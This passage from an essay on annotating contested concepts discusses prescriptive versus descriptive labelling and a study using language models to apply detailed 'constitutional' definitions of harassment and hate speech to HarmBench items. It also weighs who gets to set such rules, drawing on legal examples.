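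Authority and procedure don't guarantee a good decision, though. The rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife came from courts with the power to make it, and Hale gave a reason for it. Wives had almost no part in making it, so they had grounds to object to the procedure as well as the result. A defence of aggregation that appeals to legitimacy should therefore also show that the people most affected by a rule had a say in it.

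### Writing the rule down

Someone can write a definition and ask raters to apply it, so that a panel doesn't have to decide every case afresh. Most content moderation works this way. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation, and they call asking raters for their own views descriptive annotation. They argue that researchers should choose one or the other, because most datasets at the time mixed the two and so neither recorded what people thought nor applied a consistent rule.

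Their experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make raters agree much more often. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, and the third had only a short definition. Pairs of raters in the first group gave the same answer 73.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.20. With the detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78. With the short definition, they were 72.5% and 0.15, no better than when people gave their own views. The third group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the first, which suggests that raters fill the gaps in a short definition with their own opinions.

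Another advantage of written guidelines, according to Röttger and colleagues, is that other people can read them and object. But someone still has to choose which view the guidelines express, and may ignore minorities in doing so.

### A constitution for harassment

Guidelines that settle every difficult case soon become too long for people to remember. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) proposes having language models apply them instead. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells moderation systems, so they have an interest in the method succeeding. They write a "constitution" for each category of harm. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long and includes worked examples and rulings on unusual cases. To count as harassment, behaviour must have a real target, show hostile personal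 intent, and be sustained, coordinated or threatening. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

The comparison between models and people used 392 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. Four people labelled every item with the full constitution to hand, and three models were given the same document. The table shows how often three of the people, or the three models, were not unanimous about whether the user intended harm.

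| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 per 1,000 (17 items) | 37.9 per 1,000 (about 15 items) |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 per 1,000 (118 items) | 84.2 per 1,000 (33 items) |
| Hate speech | 23.0 per 1,000 (9 items) | 13.5 per 1,000 (about 5 items) |

The models did better in every category, but for harassment and hate speech the difference was only two to four items. A second test, on real conversations with ChatGPT, compared the constitutions with one-paragraph definitions. The largest improvement was for harassment, where two models disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the one-paragraph definition and 0.4 per 1,000 with the constitution.

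Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the people and most of the models gave different answers about intent. They found that the people had made two kinds of mistake. Some filed a request under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and so failed to also mark it as a non-violent crime. Others flagged things that sounded harmful but did not meet the written test, such as death threats against nobody in particular.

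Some departures from the rule don't look like careless errors. One item was a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution listed piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag the request. The study mentions a hundred similar cases, so piracy may account for much of the human disagreement in that category. Berlin and Swanda suggest that the annotators thought piracy wasn't really a crime. If so, the annotators misapplied the constitution, but the constitution doesn't show that they were wrong about what counts as a crime.

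### Agreement on a rule

High agreement shows that people or models can tell what a rule requires, but not that the rule captures the concept. A rule that flagged nothing would produce no disagreement. If the shop defined a manipulative message as one with more than twelve words, raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would have to label a long delivery notice manipulative.

In a more realistic example, the first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and models following it missed 65% of the HarmBench items that people had labelled as harassment. Of the 26 missed items, 17 were requests to invent defamatory content about named politicians. Version 1.5 still missed 48%. So models can agree closely on a rule that leaves out many cases people would include, though people's labels don't settle what harassment is either.

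Another HarmBench item asked for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. One of the four people marked it as hate speech. The constitution had no ruling on genocide denial, and Berlin and Swanda call this a genuine gap. If the constitution fixed the concept of hate speech, it could not have left anything out, so to recognise a gap they needed a view of hate speech that went beyond the document.

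### Whose rule is it?

A critic may say that calling a choice a stipulation hides that one side has won. If the shop adopts Group C's criterion and announces that 2% of its messages are manipulative, readers will take this as a finding about manipulation, and few will look up the definition. The US Justice Department's former, very narrow definition of torture shows how much can depend on such a choice. An official could have defended it as a working definition for legal purposes, but it also determined which interrogations would avoid being condemned as torture.

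The shop can answer part of this objection by choosing a plainer label. It could report that 2% of its messages threatened customers with some loss if they left, and Group B could accept this without giving up its view of manipulation. A regulator enforcing a ban on manipulation cannot change the label, because the law contains the disputed word.

The regulator can reply that a rule doesn't end the argument if it is dated, states its purpose and remains open to revision. Obscenity law offers some support. Justice Brennan wrote the opinion setting out the 1966 test for obscenity. When *Miller* replaced that test in 1973, he rejected both the old test and the new one, arguing that no definition of obscenity could be clear enough to give people fair warning. Trial courts had to follow the majority, but he could still argue that it was wrong, and he was doing so in *Pope* fourteen years later.

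This reply depends on what happens to the rule after someone adopts it. Labels can easily stay in use after they have served their original purpose. Berlin and Swanda point out that HarmBench does not define the boundaries of its categories, yet widely used testing tools include it, so developers who use those tools inherit its boundaries. Berlin and Swanda have not published their own constitutions, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail. That precaution is understandable, but it removes one of the main advantages of writing the rules down, which is that outsiders can read them and object.

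People affected by a rule also need a practical way to challenge it, not just the possibility in principle that it could be revised. English judges could have abandoned the exemption for husbands long before 1991, but that possibility did not help the women who married in the meantime. Customers from Group B have much less at stake, but they too need to see the shop's rule, ask for a change and get an answer. The shop should also store the version of the rule with every label, so that anyone who later trains a model on its data knows that "manipulative" meant manipulative under version 3 of a policy for approving messages.
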